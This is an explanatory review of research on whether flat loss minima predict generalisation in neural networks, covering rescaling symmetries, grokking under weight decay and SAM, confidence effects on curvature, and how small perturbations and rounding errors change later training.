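According to the flat-minima hypothesis, a network generalises better if its training loss stays low when its parameters change slightly. PAC-Bayes bounds partly support this, but in the most direct test on small transformers, the flattest networks were among those that failed to generalise. Curvature is also hard to use as a measure of flatness because it depends on how the weights are scaled and how confident the predictions are, and both can change without changing any of the network's answers.

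### The hypothesis and the rescaling objection

The hypothesis that flatter solutions generalise better goes back at least to a 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) give two reasons for it in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. First, as in the argument behind PAC-Bayes bounds, a network at a flat minimum has a short description because its weights can be specified coarsely. Second, moving the weights shifts a classifier's boundaries between classes. If these shifts leave every training example on the correct side, the boundaries must lie some way from the examples, so similar new examples should also be on the correct side.

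The main objection, raised by Dinh and colleagues in 2017, is that rescaling the weights can make a network arbitrarily sharp without changing what it computes. Suppose a network has two weights, q and k, and outputs their product. If the correct output is 1, the loss is (qk − 1)². Where qk = 1, the second derivatives are 2k² along q and 2q² along k, so the Hessian trace is 2(q² + k²).

| Weights | Output | Hessian trace | Loss after adding 0.1 to k | Loss after raising k by 10% |
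|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1, k = 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| q = 10, k = 0.1 | 1 | about 200 | 1 | 0.01 |

Both settings compute the same function, so they generalise equally well, yet one is 50 times as sharp as the other. The sharper one is more fragile under noise of a fixed absolute size, but this fragility does not predict performance on new data.

Qiao and Wang (2025) point out in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* that rescaling can make a solution arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. In the example, the trace never falls below 4 as long as the output is correct. The rescaling objection therefore proves that sharp solutions can generalise, but not that flat solutions can fail to generalise.

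Query and key matrices behave like q and k, because attention scores depend only on their product. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) notes that rotating both matrices together leaves every score the same. Rotations also preserve distances between parameter settings, so they do not affect the curvature. Stretching one matrix and shrinking the other to compensate also preserves the scores, but it changes the curvature. A head of width 64 has 4,096 independent directions that leave its scores unchanged, of which 2,016 are rotations and 2,080 are stretches.

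Many language models use rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. With these embeddings, only changes that are compatible with the rotations still cancel. In *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, Wang and Wang (2026) give the number of free directions as the width of the head, which is 64 here.

### Measures that correct for symmetry

Adaptive sharpness scales each weight's perturbation to the size of the weight, which removes the difference between the two settings of q and k (see the last column of the table). However, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* found that such measures did not correlate well with generalisation in transformers and instead tracked training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper models did better on shifted data.

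Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that adaptive sharpness fails because attention has many symmetries besides rescaling. They treat all parameter settings related by these symmetries as a single point, and measure sharpness along curved paths in the space of such points. In the example, this means describing the network by its product P = qk, so the loss (P − 1)² has a curvature of 2 at P = 1, whatever q and k are.

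The new measure was more strongly related to the generalisation gap than adaptive sharpness was, but the direction of the relationship varied. The relationship was measured by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are opposite. For 72 image transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet, the correlation was −0.41 with adaptive sharpness and about −0.7 with the new measure, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps. For BERT language models fine-tuned to compare sentences, the correlation rose from 0.06 with adaptive sharpness to as much as 0.38 with the new measure, so flatter models did somewhat better. A measure can therefore predict generalisation well in one setting without supporting the claim that flatter models generalise better.

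After removing the symmetries, we must also choose how to measure distance between the remaining points. Describing the network by P² instead of P changes the curvature at the same solution from 2 to 0.5. Da Silva and colleagues measured distance in two ways and got correlations of 0.28 and 0.38 for BERT.

Miyagawa fixes one measure of distance and derives a limit on sharpness from the training procedure. If training with batch size B and learning rate η does not, on average, enlarge small disturbances around a solution that fits the data exactly, the corrected Hessian trace is at most 2B/η, or 100 for a batch of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1. In a network of ten ReLU units, all 11 combinations of batch size and learning rate that met this condition stayed within the limit. A guarantee for new data also requires assuming that the training inputs lie close enough to the inputs the network will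 receive.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) measures sharpness with an entropy of the Hessian, which depends on how evenly the curvature is spread across directions rather than how large it is. The paper reports a strong correlation between this measure and generalisation in several convolutional networks and a small vision transformer. Like the other correlations, this one does not show that flatness causes generalisation, because a training setting may affect both.

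### Grokking, weight decay and SAM

Grokking allows a more direct test, because it separates fitting the training data from generalising. In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers below some prime p and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 113, the answer for 100 and 50 is 37. A small transformer trained on some of the possible pairs soon gets all of those pairs right but does badly on the rest. Thousands of steps later, its accuracy on the remaining pairs can rise suddenly to nearly 100%. By then, it represents numbers as positions on circles, which lets it add them by combining rotations.

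Weight decay is the best-known way to bring this about. At every step, training multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength, before adding the usual update. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight that receives no other updates halves in about 700 steps. Varma and colleagues explained in 2023 why this favours generalisation. A network that stores each pair separately needs larger weights to reach a given confidence than one that uses the same rule for all pairs, so decay gradually favours the shared rule over memorising.

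Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, favours flat solutions instead. Each step has two stages:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w, and move a distance ρ straight uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at that point, return to w, and use the new gradient for the update.

The example with q and k shows how this reduces sharpness. Suppose q is 10 and k fluctuates around 0.1. Under ordinary gradient descent, the slope with respect to q is 0.022 at k = 0.11, which pushes q down, and −0.018 at k = 0.09, which pushes q up, so the two nearly cancel. With ρ = 0.05, SAM computes these gradients near k = 0.16 and k = 0.04 instead, where the slopes are 0.192 and −0.048. The average downward push on q is then 36 times as strong as under ordinary gradient descent. As q shrinks, k grows to keep the product near 1, and the network moves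 towards the flatter setting.

### The case that flatness is necessary

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, argue that a network cannot generalise well without being flat in a particular sense. They use relative flatness, which considers only the last weight matrix w:

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ · tr H_st.

The sum runs over all pairs of rows s and t, and H_st contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those two rows. Despite the name, a larger value means a sharper solution. In practice they calculate a simpler upper bound, ‖w‖² tr H, which Walter and colleagues also used in their work on adversarial attacks. If we treat k as the last layer of the two-weight network, the bound is k² × 2q² = 2(qk)², which equals 2 for both settings in the table.

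In the first experiment, a two-layer transformer learned modular arithmetic from half of the number pairs over a million training steps. Relative flatness stayed high while the network was memorising and fell sharply around the time it began to generalise. Neural collapse, in which the last layer's inputs cluster tightly around one point per class, appeared earlier. Preventing these clusters in an image classifier did not reduce its accuracy, so neural collapse is not necessary for generalisation.

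To test flatness in the same way, Han and colleagues rewarded sharpness by subtracting a multiple of κ from the training loss. With this term in place throughout training, a convolutional network's validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs stayed around 60%, against a best of about 78%. For a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, it was around 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the term partway through, accuracy recovered, and κ on CIFAR-10 fell from 2,210 to 1.9. Two small pretrained language models, TinyBERT and DistilGPT2, showed a similar delay when fine-tuned to classify sentences.

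The intervention changed more than flatness, because rewarding κ also rewards uncertain predictions. For a single example, κ is ‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), where φ is the input to the last layer, and the sum is larger when the prediction is less certain. Han and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding uncertainty conflicts with the ordinary loss, which rewards confident and correct predictions.

The conflict appears to have been severe. The CIFAR-10 runs held ‖φ‖ at 1 and ‖w‖ at no more than 50 to keep training stable. With ten classes, the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is at most 0.9, which it reaches when all classes are equally likely. The highest possible κ is therefore 2,250, and the measured 2,210 is 98% of that. At this level, the network can give its most likely class an average probability of no more than about 22%. A network whose predictions must stay this close to uniform may learn slowly for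 reasons unrelated to the shape of the loss landscape. The recovery is also hard to interpret, because standard regularisation began when the sharpness term was removed and contributed to the improvement.

Their evidence is also one-sided. Penalising flatness delayed generalisation, but they concede that encouraging flatness does not improve generalisation much. The underlying theory does not guarantee an improvement, because it assumes that the training examples, as the last layer receives them, are representative of new data. This assumption is false for a network that has only memorised its training examples.

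### Flat transformers that never generalised

In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) tested whether flatness alone can trigger grokking. He trained transformers with one layer (about 227,000 parameters) and two layers (about 427,000) on addition modulo 97 and 113. Each network trained on 30% of the pairs, with all of them in every batch. He compared training without regularisation, with weight decay, with SAM, and with both, using nine values of SAM's ρ from 0.01 to 1.25 and five random starts for each combination. A run counted as generalising if its accuracy exceeded 99% on both training and validation pairs.

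None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, but 99% of the 200 runs with weight decay (with or without SAM) did. The table shows averages for one-layer networks on addition modulo 113, with ρ = 0.5 where SAM was used.

| Training | Runs that generalised | Epochs needed | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Relative flatness (lower is flatter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | – | 0.0021 | 48 |
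| SAM | 0 of 5 | – | 0.00003 | 0.28 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 5,538 | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| SAM and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 1,890 | 1.3 | 1,562 |

Even the unregularised memorising networks were about 26 times as flat as those that generalised with weight decay, as measured by the largest eigenvalue. That comparison reverses under relative flatness, but the SAM-only networks are still the flattest. Low sharpness was therefore not sufficient for generalisation by either measure. It was also not necessary in absolute terms, since networks generalised with a relative flatness above 1,500, where higher values mean greater sharpness.

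These results do not contradict Han and colleagues' main observation about grokking, which concerns a fall in κ during a run. Harwani reports curvature only at the end of training, averaged over three runs that often differed widely.

The final values are especially hard to interpret for two-layer networks trained with weight decay alone, whose largest eigenvalue averaged 59,100 for addition modulo 113. Nearly all of these networks passed 99% accuracy during training, but their average validation accuracy at the end was 88% for modulus 113 and 82% for modulus 97. Some had evidently lost the solution by then, so the extreme sharpness may come from networks that no longer generalised. The one-layer networks are better evidence because they kept their accuracy.

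The memorising runs mostly had validation accuracies between 30% and 45%, whereas guessing would give about 1%. Many averages were very close to 30%, which is also the share of pairs in the training set. One would expect this figure if the validation data included training pairs with the two numbers swapped, although Harwani describes the pairs as unordered. An accuracy of 30% is therefore weak evidence that these networks had partly learned the rule.

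### Why SAM speeds up grokking

SAM helped once weight decay was present. The largest speed-up was in a one-layer network on addition modulo 97 with ρ = 1, which reached 99% accuracy in about a quarter of the epochs needed with weight decay alone. The largest speed-ups for two-layer networks were 2.0-fold and 1.6-fold, and one setting was slightly slower than weight decay alone. Since SAM computes two gradients per step, a fourfold speed-up in epochs only about halves the computation, and a twofold speed-up doesn't reduce it. Harwani found similar speed-ups in image and text classifiers.

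It is less clear that flatness caused the speed-up. In the one-layer networks, adding SAM to weight decay usually left the final solution sharper than weight decay alone, as the table shows for ρ = 0.5. Networks trained with SAM may still have passed through flatter regions earlier in training, but measurements of the final solution cannot show this.

Harwani proposes an explanation based on stability. Gradient descent with learning rate η moves away from a minimum if the curvature λ in some direction exceeds 2/η. Under a quadratic approximation, SAM behaves as if the curvature were λ(1 + γλ), where γ grows with ρ. Some memorising solutions are therefore stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM. In his model, this happens once weight decay has made the network's incoming weights small enough. SAM would then drive the network out of the memorising solution sooner than gradient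 descent would.

### Equal flatness, different generalisation

The same paper proves that memorising and generalising solutions can be equally flat. The proof is for a network with one layer of ReLU units and a squared-error loss. Its task is to multiply the first two entries of a string of d numbers, each +1 or −1.

The memorising network has one unit for each of its n training strings. Each unit's incoming weights are r times its string, and its bias is −r(d − 1). When the input is that string, the unit's total input is rd − r(d − 1) = r. Any other string differs in at least one place, which lowers the total by at least 2r, so the unit stays off. The outgoing weight is the correct answer divided by r, which makes the output exactly right. On strings outside the training set, the network outputs zero.

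The generalising network has one unit for each possible pattern of the first C entries, where C is at least 2. It works the same way but ignores the other entries, so the right unit switches on for every possible string.

In both networks, exactly one unit is active for each training string. The output's slope is r with respect to that unit's outgoing weight, and ±1/r with respect to its bias and each of its d incoming weights. The sum of the squared slopes is therefore r² + (d + 1)/r² in both networks. Since both fit the data exactly, this sum is the trace of the Hessian (with the loss defined as half the squared error), so the two networks have the same trace.

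The size of the weights can distinguish the memorising network from the generalising one even when their traces are equal. With d = 10, r = 1, C = 2 and 100 training strings, both networks have a trace of 12. The memorising network has 100 units with a squared norm of 92 each, or 9,200 in total, while the generalising network has four units with a squared norm of 4 each, or 16 in total. Weight decay would therefore strongly favour the generalising network.

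The largest eigenvalue gives a different result again. In the memorising network, every training string uses its own unit, so the curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions with an eigenvalue of 0.12 each. In the generalising network, many strings share a unit and its weights, which concentrates the curvature. Its largest eigenvalue is at least 1, more than eight times as high. A method that minimised only the largest eigenvalue would therefore choose the memorising network. In the trained transformers, the largest eigenvalue was also smaller in the memorising networks.

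The generalising solution has a higher curvature than this memorising solution, whose curvature is 0.12, and that also weakens the stability argument. Any learning rate and ρ that make SAM leave the memorising solution would make it leave the generalising one too. The argument therefore can't explain why SAM settles on this generalising solution, although it can explain why SAM leaves the memorising one.

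### Confidence makes the loss look flat

The scaling test by Walter and colleagues showed that, under cross-entropy loss, greater confidence also makes a network look flatter, even if its answers stay the same. The rescaling corrections do not solve this problem. With two classes, the curvature of the loss in the logit margin (the difference between the two logits) is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. At a margin of 5, p is 0.9933 and the curvature is 0.0066. At a margin of 10, the curvature is 0.000045, about 146 times smaller.

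Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles the margin and reduces relative flatness about 37-fold. Han and colleagues' theory relies on the same effect. They prove that neural collapse leads to low κ by letting the last layer's weights grow, which makes the predictions increasingly confident while the clusters stay the same.

Qiao and Wang prove that this can make even a badly overfitted network flat. They consider networks with one layer of ReLU units and a single number as input, trained on n evenly spaced points. For any labels, including random ones, some network outputs +γ or −γ at every point with the correct sign and has a largest Hessian eigenvalue of at most a constant times

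(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

For 100 points, this expression falls from about 4.5 at γ = 10 to 3 × 10⁻⁸ at γ = 30. With squared error the result is the opposite, because any network that fits noisy labels exactly must be sharp.

Flatness does provably help under certain conditions. If the weights are bounded, the generalisation gap is bounded too. If the network is also assumed to generalise to some extent already, flat solutions come close to the best possible accuracy in the region where predictions remain uncertain. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, so it tends to keep a network out of the range of weights where flatness has little bearing on generalisation.

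Confidence can even move flatness and the generalisation gap in opposite directions. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) describes an experiment that scaled up the weights of a two-layer digit classifier after training. This made both correct and wrong predictions more confident, so the loss on misclassified test images rose and the gap widened. With very large scaling, the gap narrowed again. Accuracy stayed the same throughout because the scaling did not change which class had the highest score.

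Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose a measure that approximately counts the directions with substantial curvature. They show that it captures the expected generalisation gap when, among other conditions, the network's confidence matches its accuracy. It still gives reliable estimates for other networks if they are not overly confident. A transformer that has memorised its training pairs and is wrong on most others is clearly overconfident.

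### Does confidence explain the flat memorising runs?

Larger margins could explain much of the difference in relative flatness between networks trained with and without SAM. SAM lowers the loss at perturbed parameters, and a network can do this by increasing its margins on the training pairs. In the one-layer networks above, relative flatness was about 175 times lower with SAM than without regularisation. If nothing else differed, a rise of about 5 in the typical margin would be enough to produce that gap. Harwani warns that relative flatness changes with confidence, but so does the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a cross-entropy loss.

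His tables do not include the networks' margins or training losses, so they are not enough to determine whether flatter solutions generalise better. They include the largest eigenvalue divided by the squared norm of the weights, but this corrects for neither confidence nor scale. If a network's function does not depend on the overall size of its weights, doubling them divides the curvature by four, so correcting for scale requires multiplying by the squared norm instead of dividing. Judging from the averages, the memorising one-layer networks would still be flatter after that correction.

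A fairer comparison would rescale each network's logits until all the networks have the same training loss, then measure the curvature. One could also add noise to each weight in proportion to its size and count how many answers change. If the memorising networks were more fragile by these measures, their apparent flatness would come only from their confidence.

Confidence cannot be the whole explanation. The proof with ReLU units uses squared error as the loss, and both networks fit the training data exactly, so neither is more confident on that data. The two networks are still equally flat, but only one generalises.

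A transformer can also generalise while its confidence on the training pairs falls. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, where "flat" means that the training loss stays nearly constant over time, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained a one-block transformer on addition modulo 89 and 113 while slowly reducing a number that multiplies all its logits. Its accuracy on new pairs approached 100%, yet its training loss rose. The rise reflects lower confidence, because the transformer answered every training pair correctly at each recorded checkpoint. As long as the correct answer's probability p stays above one half, lower confidence means a larger p(1 − p), which tends to make the loss sharper. The experiment therefore shows how a network could become sharper as it generalises, although they did not measure curvature in the weights.

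They also trained 20 networks with a single hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Over a period fixed in advance, each network's training loss varied by less than 8% while its accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90%. When a new output layer was fitted to the hidden units' activations on the training pairs, it reached 90% accuracy on new pairs over 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. So the hidden layer had learned something useful well before the network's answers improved, and neither training loss nor training accuracy showed this.

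Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, propose a different signal of grokking. For each example, they use distances between logits to compute a ratio comparing how well its own class represents it with how well the whole training set does. In modular arithmetic, the ratio's average over the training examples rose before validation accuracy did. The ratio may be a useful early sign, but distances between logits also grow with confidence, so it has the same weakness as curvature. They did not intervene on the ratio, so the experiment does not show that it plays a causal role.

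### When flatter does mean better

Fan and colleagues measured flatness by estimating the volume of the low-loss region around a solution, without using curvature. They moved the network's weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each layer, and recorded how far they could go before the training loss exceeded a threshold. They estimated the volume from these distances.

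In a network with one hidden layer trained on arithmetic modulo 97, this volume shrank steadily during grokking. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, the volume fell considerably and test accuracy rose greatly, while the training loss hardly changed. Because the loss changed so little, a large change in confidence is a less likely explanation here than in the comparison of SAM and weight decay. The generalising solution was simple but sharp, so a solution can have a short description and still need precise weights.

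On images, the relationship between flatness and generalisation depended on whether the training method or the amount of data varied. When only the training method varied, flatter solutions tended to generalise better, and SAM found solutions with larger low-loss volumes and modestly higher test accuracy. When the amount of data varied, the relationship reversed. Measured by loss on the same 60 handwritten digits, networks trained on only those 60 had much larger low-loss regions than networks trained on all 60,000, although the latter were far more accurate on new digits. The best solutions were sharp, but most sharp solutions generalised badly, including those from networks trained on additional wrong labels.

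## What happens when parameters are perturbed during training and training goes on?

Further training can undo, preserve or amplify a change to a transformer's weights. An amplified change can alter many of the model's predictions without making the model clearly worse on average.

### Training two copies side by side

To see how a perturbation affects later training, researchers copy a checkpoint, perturb one copy and train both on the same batches in the same order. The learning rates, random seeds and order of arithmetic operations must also match. Two unperturbed copies would then stay identical to the last digit, so any difference between the final networks comes from the perturbation.

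If training continues after a perturbation, the perturbation can shrink or grow, unlike in a finished network. If the loss has curvature h along some direction, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a small displacement in that direction by about 1 − ηh. The table shows the result for η = 0.1.

| Curvature h | Factor per step | Size after 20 steps, relative to the original displacement |
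|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.05 | 2.7 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 3,300 |

A perturbation along the direction with curvature 5 raises the loss at once, but further training quickly reverses it. A perturbation along a flat direction does no immediate damage, and training does not remove it. Perturbations grow along directions where the curvature is negative or above 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

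Training can also restore what a network computes without restoring its weights. Take the network with two weights, q and k, whose loss is (qk − 1)². Suppose both weights are 1 and a perturbation moves q to 1.2. Gradient descent with very small steps then ends near q = 1.115 and k = 0.897. The product is 1 again, but neither weight has returned to its old value.

### Loss barriers

Distance between weights is therefore a poor test of whether two copies have reached different solutions. A common alternative is the loss barrier, which measures how far the loss rises on the straight line between them. For two networks with weights θ and θ′, it is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

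L(αθ + (1−α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1−α)L(θ′).

The last two terms subtract the loss expected if it changed linearly between the endpoints. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the loss peaks at 2.1 halfway between them, the barrier is 2. A barrier near zero means that the two networks lie in the same low-loss region, at least along the straight line between them.

Two networks can compute the same function even when the barrier between them is high. In the two-weight example, q = k = 1 and q = k = −1 both give the correct product. Halfway between them, both weights are zero and the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. Transformers have many symmetries of this kind, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how using these symmetries to align two networks can lower or remove the barrier between them.

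### Changing one weight at the start

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) used paired training on ResNet-20, a convolutional network that classifies small photographs. They changed one of its roughly one million weights by about 0.01% of a weight's typical starting size, which is less than the rounding differences that computer hardware ordinarily introduces. When they made this change at the start of training, a loss barrier separated the two copies at the end.

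In runs of 25,000 steps, changing all the weights by 0.01% at the start led to large barriers, but the same change had much less effect after only 125 steps. Sensitivity fell rapidly over the first 500 steps. Halfway through training, Altıntaş and colleagues needed changes of about 10% of the network's initial size to produce a barrier.

Early on, the direction of the change made little difference. Later, random noise did less harm than a change of the same size along the gradient of a randomly chosen batch. This fits a loss landscape with a few steep directions, since gradients tend to point along those more than random noise does. The simple model of repeated multiplication fits less well, because neither the barriers nor the distances between the copies grew exponentially over training.

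The two copies probably computed different functions. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers, although a better matching method might have. Pairs with higher barriers between them also had less similar activations just before the output.

The early perturbation changed which solution training found, but did not make it generalise worse. Average test accuracy was between 88% and 90% in every training set-up, and the height of the barrier was unrelated to accuracy. Averaging the outputs of the two copies gave better accuracy when the copies were less alike.

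Training was less sensitive with a longer warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually, and with a wider and shallower network. Combining the two did not remove the sensitivity at the start of training. Adam, the training rule used for most transformers, increased the sensitivity. For both weight decay and larger batches, the effect reported in the paper's main text is the opposite of the one reported in its appendix.

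The only transformers Altıntaş and colleagues tested were pretrained models that they fine-tuned: image classifiers with 86 to 632 million parameters, several BERT language models and OLMo-1B. As in ResNet-20, earlier and larger perturbations led to higher barriers between the copies. In some of the BERT experiments, the distance between the copies' weights was almost unrelated to the barrier. The single-weight result comes from a convolutional network, so it does not show that the same happens in a transformer trained from scratch.

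### What Adam carries from step to step

Liu and colleagues studied a transformer during pretraining, in the experiment with 76.8 million parameters. They trained it with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, called moments. If g is the current gradient,

m ← β₁m + (1−β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1−β₂)g².

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients (the first moment, m) and of their squares (the second moment, v). Apart from a correction early in training, it changes the weight by −η · m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. The next update can therefore differ between two checkpoints with identical weights if their moments differ.

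Dividing by √v can magnify small differences. If √v is 0.001, changing m by 0.0000005 alters the step by 0.05% of the learning rate. If √v is 0.000001, the same change alters it by almost half the learning rate. So a weight with tiny recent gradients can respond strongly to a small disturbance even when the loss curve looks smooth.

Liu and colleagues perturbed the weights, the first moments or the second moments, leaving the other two unchanged. Each perturbation had a random direction and, at the main setting, was 10⁻⁵ times as long as the quantity it changed. After 200 more steps, they took the difference between the perturbed and original copies' updates and divided its length by the length of the original copy's update. The moments were about as sensitive as the weights. Averaged over ten checkpoints, this distance was 0.51 for changes to the weights or the first moments and 0.53 for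 changes to the second moments.

Making a perturbation to the weights ten times smaller or larger hardly changed the final distance between the copies, evidently because the gap grew until it levelled off.

### A sensitive checkpoint and a stable one

The checkpoint at which weights are perturbed matters much more than the size of the perturbation. In a run of 5,000 steps, Liu and colleagues compared a weight change of 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000 with the same change at step 4,000. The last three rows of the table describe continuations of 1,000 steps.

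| Measure | Changed at step 2,000 | Changed at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Update distance after 200 steps | 0.960 | 0.039 |
| Top predictions that differ | about 27% | 1% to 1.5% |
| Generated continuations that are identical | 0% | 75% |
| Benchmark answers that are the same | 87% | 99% |

The contrast was already present after 200 steps. From step 2,000, the small change altered 35.7% of top predictions and 16.2% of benchmark answers, and left only one of 128 generated continuations the same. Liu and colleagues describe the copies' updates at that point as nearly independent, which overstates the difference. Two unrelated updates of equal length would have a distance of about 1.41, which corresponds to an angle of 90 degrees, while the copies' distance of 0.96 corresponds to about 57 degrees.

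They repeated the comparison in two more training runs with different random seeds. Each run had a sensitive checkpoint and a stable one. The sensitive checkpoint came at step 1,500 in one run, with an update distance of 0.957, and at step 3,500 in the other, with an update distance of only 0.236.

In all three runs the stable checkpoint came later, when the learning rate was lower. The rate rose for 1,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, so at step 2,000 it was almost four times as high as at step 4,000. Across the ten checkpoints of the main run, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the final update distance. The score that Liu and colleagues had designed to identify sensitive checkpoints from the weights and moments had a correlation of only 0.64.

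A closer comparison also suggests that much of the stability at step 4,000 may come from smaller training steps rather than from a special property of the weights. Among checkpoints from different runs matched by step, learning rate and validation loss, those with higher scores had almost the same update distances as those with lower scores, with a typical difference of 0.003.

The effect was much weaker in OLMo-1B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters that Liu and colleagues trained further from a released version. On average, perturbations changed about 2.3% of its top predictions and a third of its generated continuations. The difference in loss halved between 200 and 1,000 steps, from 0.0006 to 0.0002 nats after rounding, but the share of changed predictions stayed the same. The peak learning rate was a fortieth of that for the small model, and the figures average several checkpoints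 instead of describing the most sensitive one, so they do not show that larger models are inherently more stable.

### Why the average loss hides changed predictions

In the 76.8-million-parameter model, average loss on held-out text differed by at most 0.06 nats between the perturbed and unperturbed copies. The copies could still differ in many of their top predictions, because a small change in probability can change the top prediction when two tokens are almost tied.

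Suppose one copy gives "cat" a probability of 31% and "dog" 30%, and the other copy reverses these figures. Their top predictions differ, and the second copy's loss is 0.033 nats higher if the correct word is "cat" and 0.033 nats lower if it is "dog". Over many such cases, these differences nearly cancel. If the top logit leads the next by 4, the prediction cannot change unless some logit moves by at least 2.

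Benchmark scores can hide changes in the same way. On 200 two-choice questions about everyday physical situations, both copies scored 56% but disagreed on 28 questions. With only two options, exactly one copy was right in each disagreement, so the perturbed copy must have lost 14 correct answers and gained 14 others.

Generated text makes small differences between models more visible, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If two models had a 1% chance of choosing different tokens at each step, they would produce the same 64 tokens only 53% of the time. After the first difference, they are continuing different texts. Two models can therefore have nearly equal average quality even if few of their continuations are identical.

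Training on different batches can change a model's predictions more than these perturbations do. In a separate OLMo-1B experiment that used the Muon training rule for most matrices, Liu and colleagues trained one copy on different batches from step 1,000 onwards. After 200 steps, 8.7% of top predictions differed, compared with at most 1.9% after any perturbation of the weights or moments.

### The price of keeping two copies together

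Liu and colleagues also tried to prevent the divergence. When their score was high, they lowered the learning rate, shrank the first moments, slowed changes to the second moments and limited the size of each update. At step 2,000, this reduced the share of changed top predictions from 35.7% to 0.83%, and 88.3% of generated continuations stayed the same.

The treatment raised the final validation loss from 3.919 to 4.030 nats, or from about 50 to 56 in perplexity. This increase of 0.11 nats was larger than the change in average loss caused by the perturbation. A stronger version of the treatment kept the copies even closer together but raised the loss to 4.143. The treatment makes sense for someone who needs reproducible predictions, but it did not improve generalisation.

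Timing the interventions by gradient size worked almost as well as timing them by the score. With gradient size, 0.76% of predictions changed and the validation loss was 4.028, though fewer continuations were identical. The evidence that gentler training reduces divergence is stronger than the evidence for using the score to time it.

### Rounding errors and grokking

Perturbations also arise without anyone adding noise. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1.

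In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) tested whether such differences affect grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on new data. The model was a two-layer transformer with 11,856 parameters and vectors of 16 numbers. Ootani started every run from the same pretrained weights and trained the model to add two digits modulo 10. The random seed determined which pairs were in the training set and the order of the batches. A run counted as grokking if its best accuracy on held-out pairs reached 70%.

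For each of 300 seeds, Ootani trained once with one processor thread and once with four. The number of threads changes the order in which the processor adds numbers, but not the intended calculation. The outcome changed for 49 seeds (16%), of which 28 failed with one thread and succeeded with four, and 21 did the reverse. In total, 74 runs succeeded with one thread and 81 with four, a difference that chance can easily explain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends from 6.9 percentage points in favour of four threads to 2.2 in favour of one.

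A comparison between an ordinary processor (CPU) and a graphics processor (GPU) had a similar result. The outcome changed for 19 of 100 seeds, but the totals were almost the same, with 86 seeds succeeding on the CPU and 85 on the GPU. Moving from four threads to 16 changed nothing, because the sums were done in the same order either way, and a direct check found that the final weights were identical.

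The seed still had some influence. Given the success rates, about 115 of the 300 pairs in the thread experiment would have disagreed if a seed's two outcomes were unrelated, but only 49 did. In the device experiment, about 25 of the 100 pairs would have disagreed, and 19 did, so knowing that a seed had succeeded on the CPU helped only modestly in predicting its result on the GPU.

Some outcomes may have changed only because accuracy moved slightly across the 70% threshold. There are only 100 pairs of digits, so the held-out set is small and a few answers can decide the result. But rounding often changed accuracy by much more. One seed's accuracy fell from 80% to zero, another's rose from 25% to 100%, and the average change between one and four threads was 17 percentage points. With thresholds of 60% to 80%, the number of changed outcomes ranged from 45 to 62 for threads and from 8 to 23 for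 devices.

These rounding differences recur at every training step, whereas Liu and colleagues applied single perturbations. The experiment shows that the differences can determine whether a run generalises, but not how much one isolated rounding error would matter.

### What a single run can show

Suppose a network groks in 25% of runs and a new setting does not change that rate. If a researcher trains one network with each setting, using different seeds, the outcomes will differ 37.5% of the time, wrongly suggesting that the setting has an effect.

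Ootani's early results suggested that changing the thread count lowered the rate of grokking from 95% to 55%, and that using a GPU lowered it to 45%. Both effects disappeared in the larger paired experiments. Pairing runs by seed helps because both runs share their training examples and batch order, but it still takes many pairs to distinguish a harmful change from one that only alters which runs grok.

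Running more seeds does not prevent every false conclusion. All ten runs failed to learn a harder task, the sum of two products modulo 10, when trained on about 8% of the possible inputs, so the model seemed unable to learn it. With 40% of the inputs, it learned the task reliably. Ootani lists this with the false effects caused by seeds, but the ten seeds had agreed, and the mistake was to generalise from one amount of training data.

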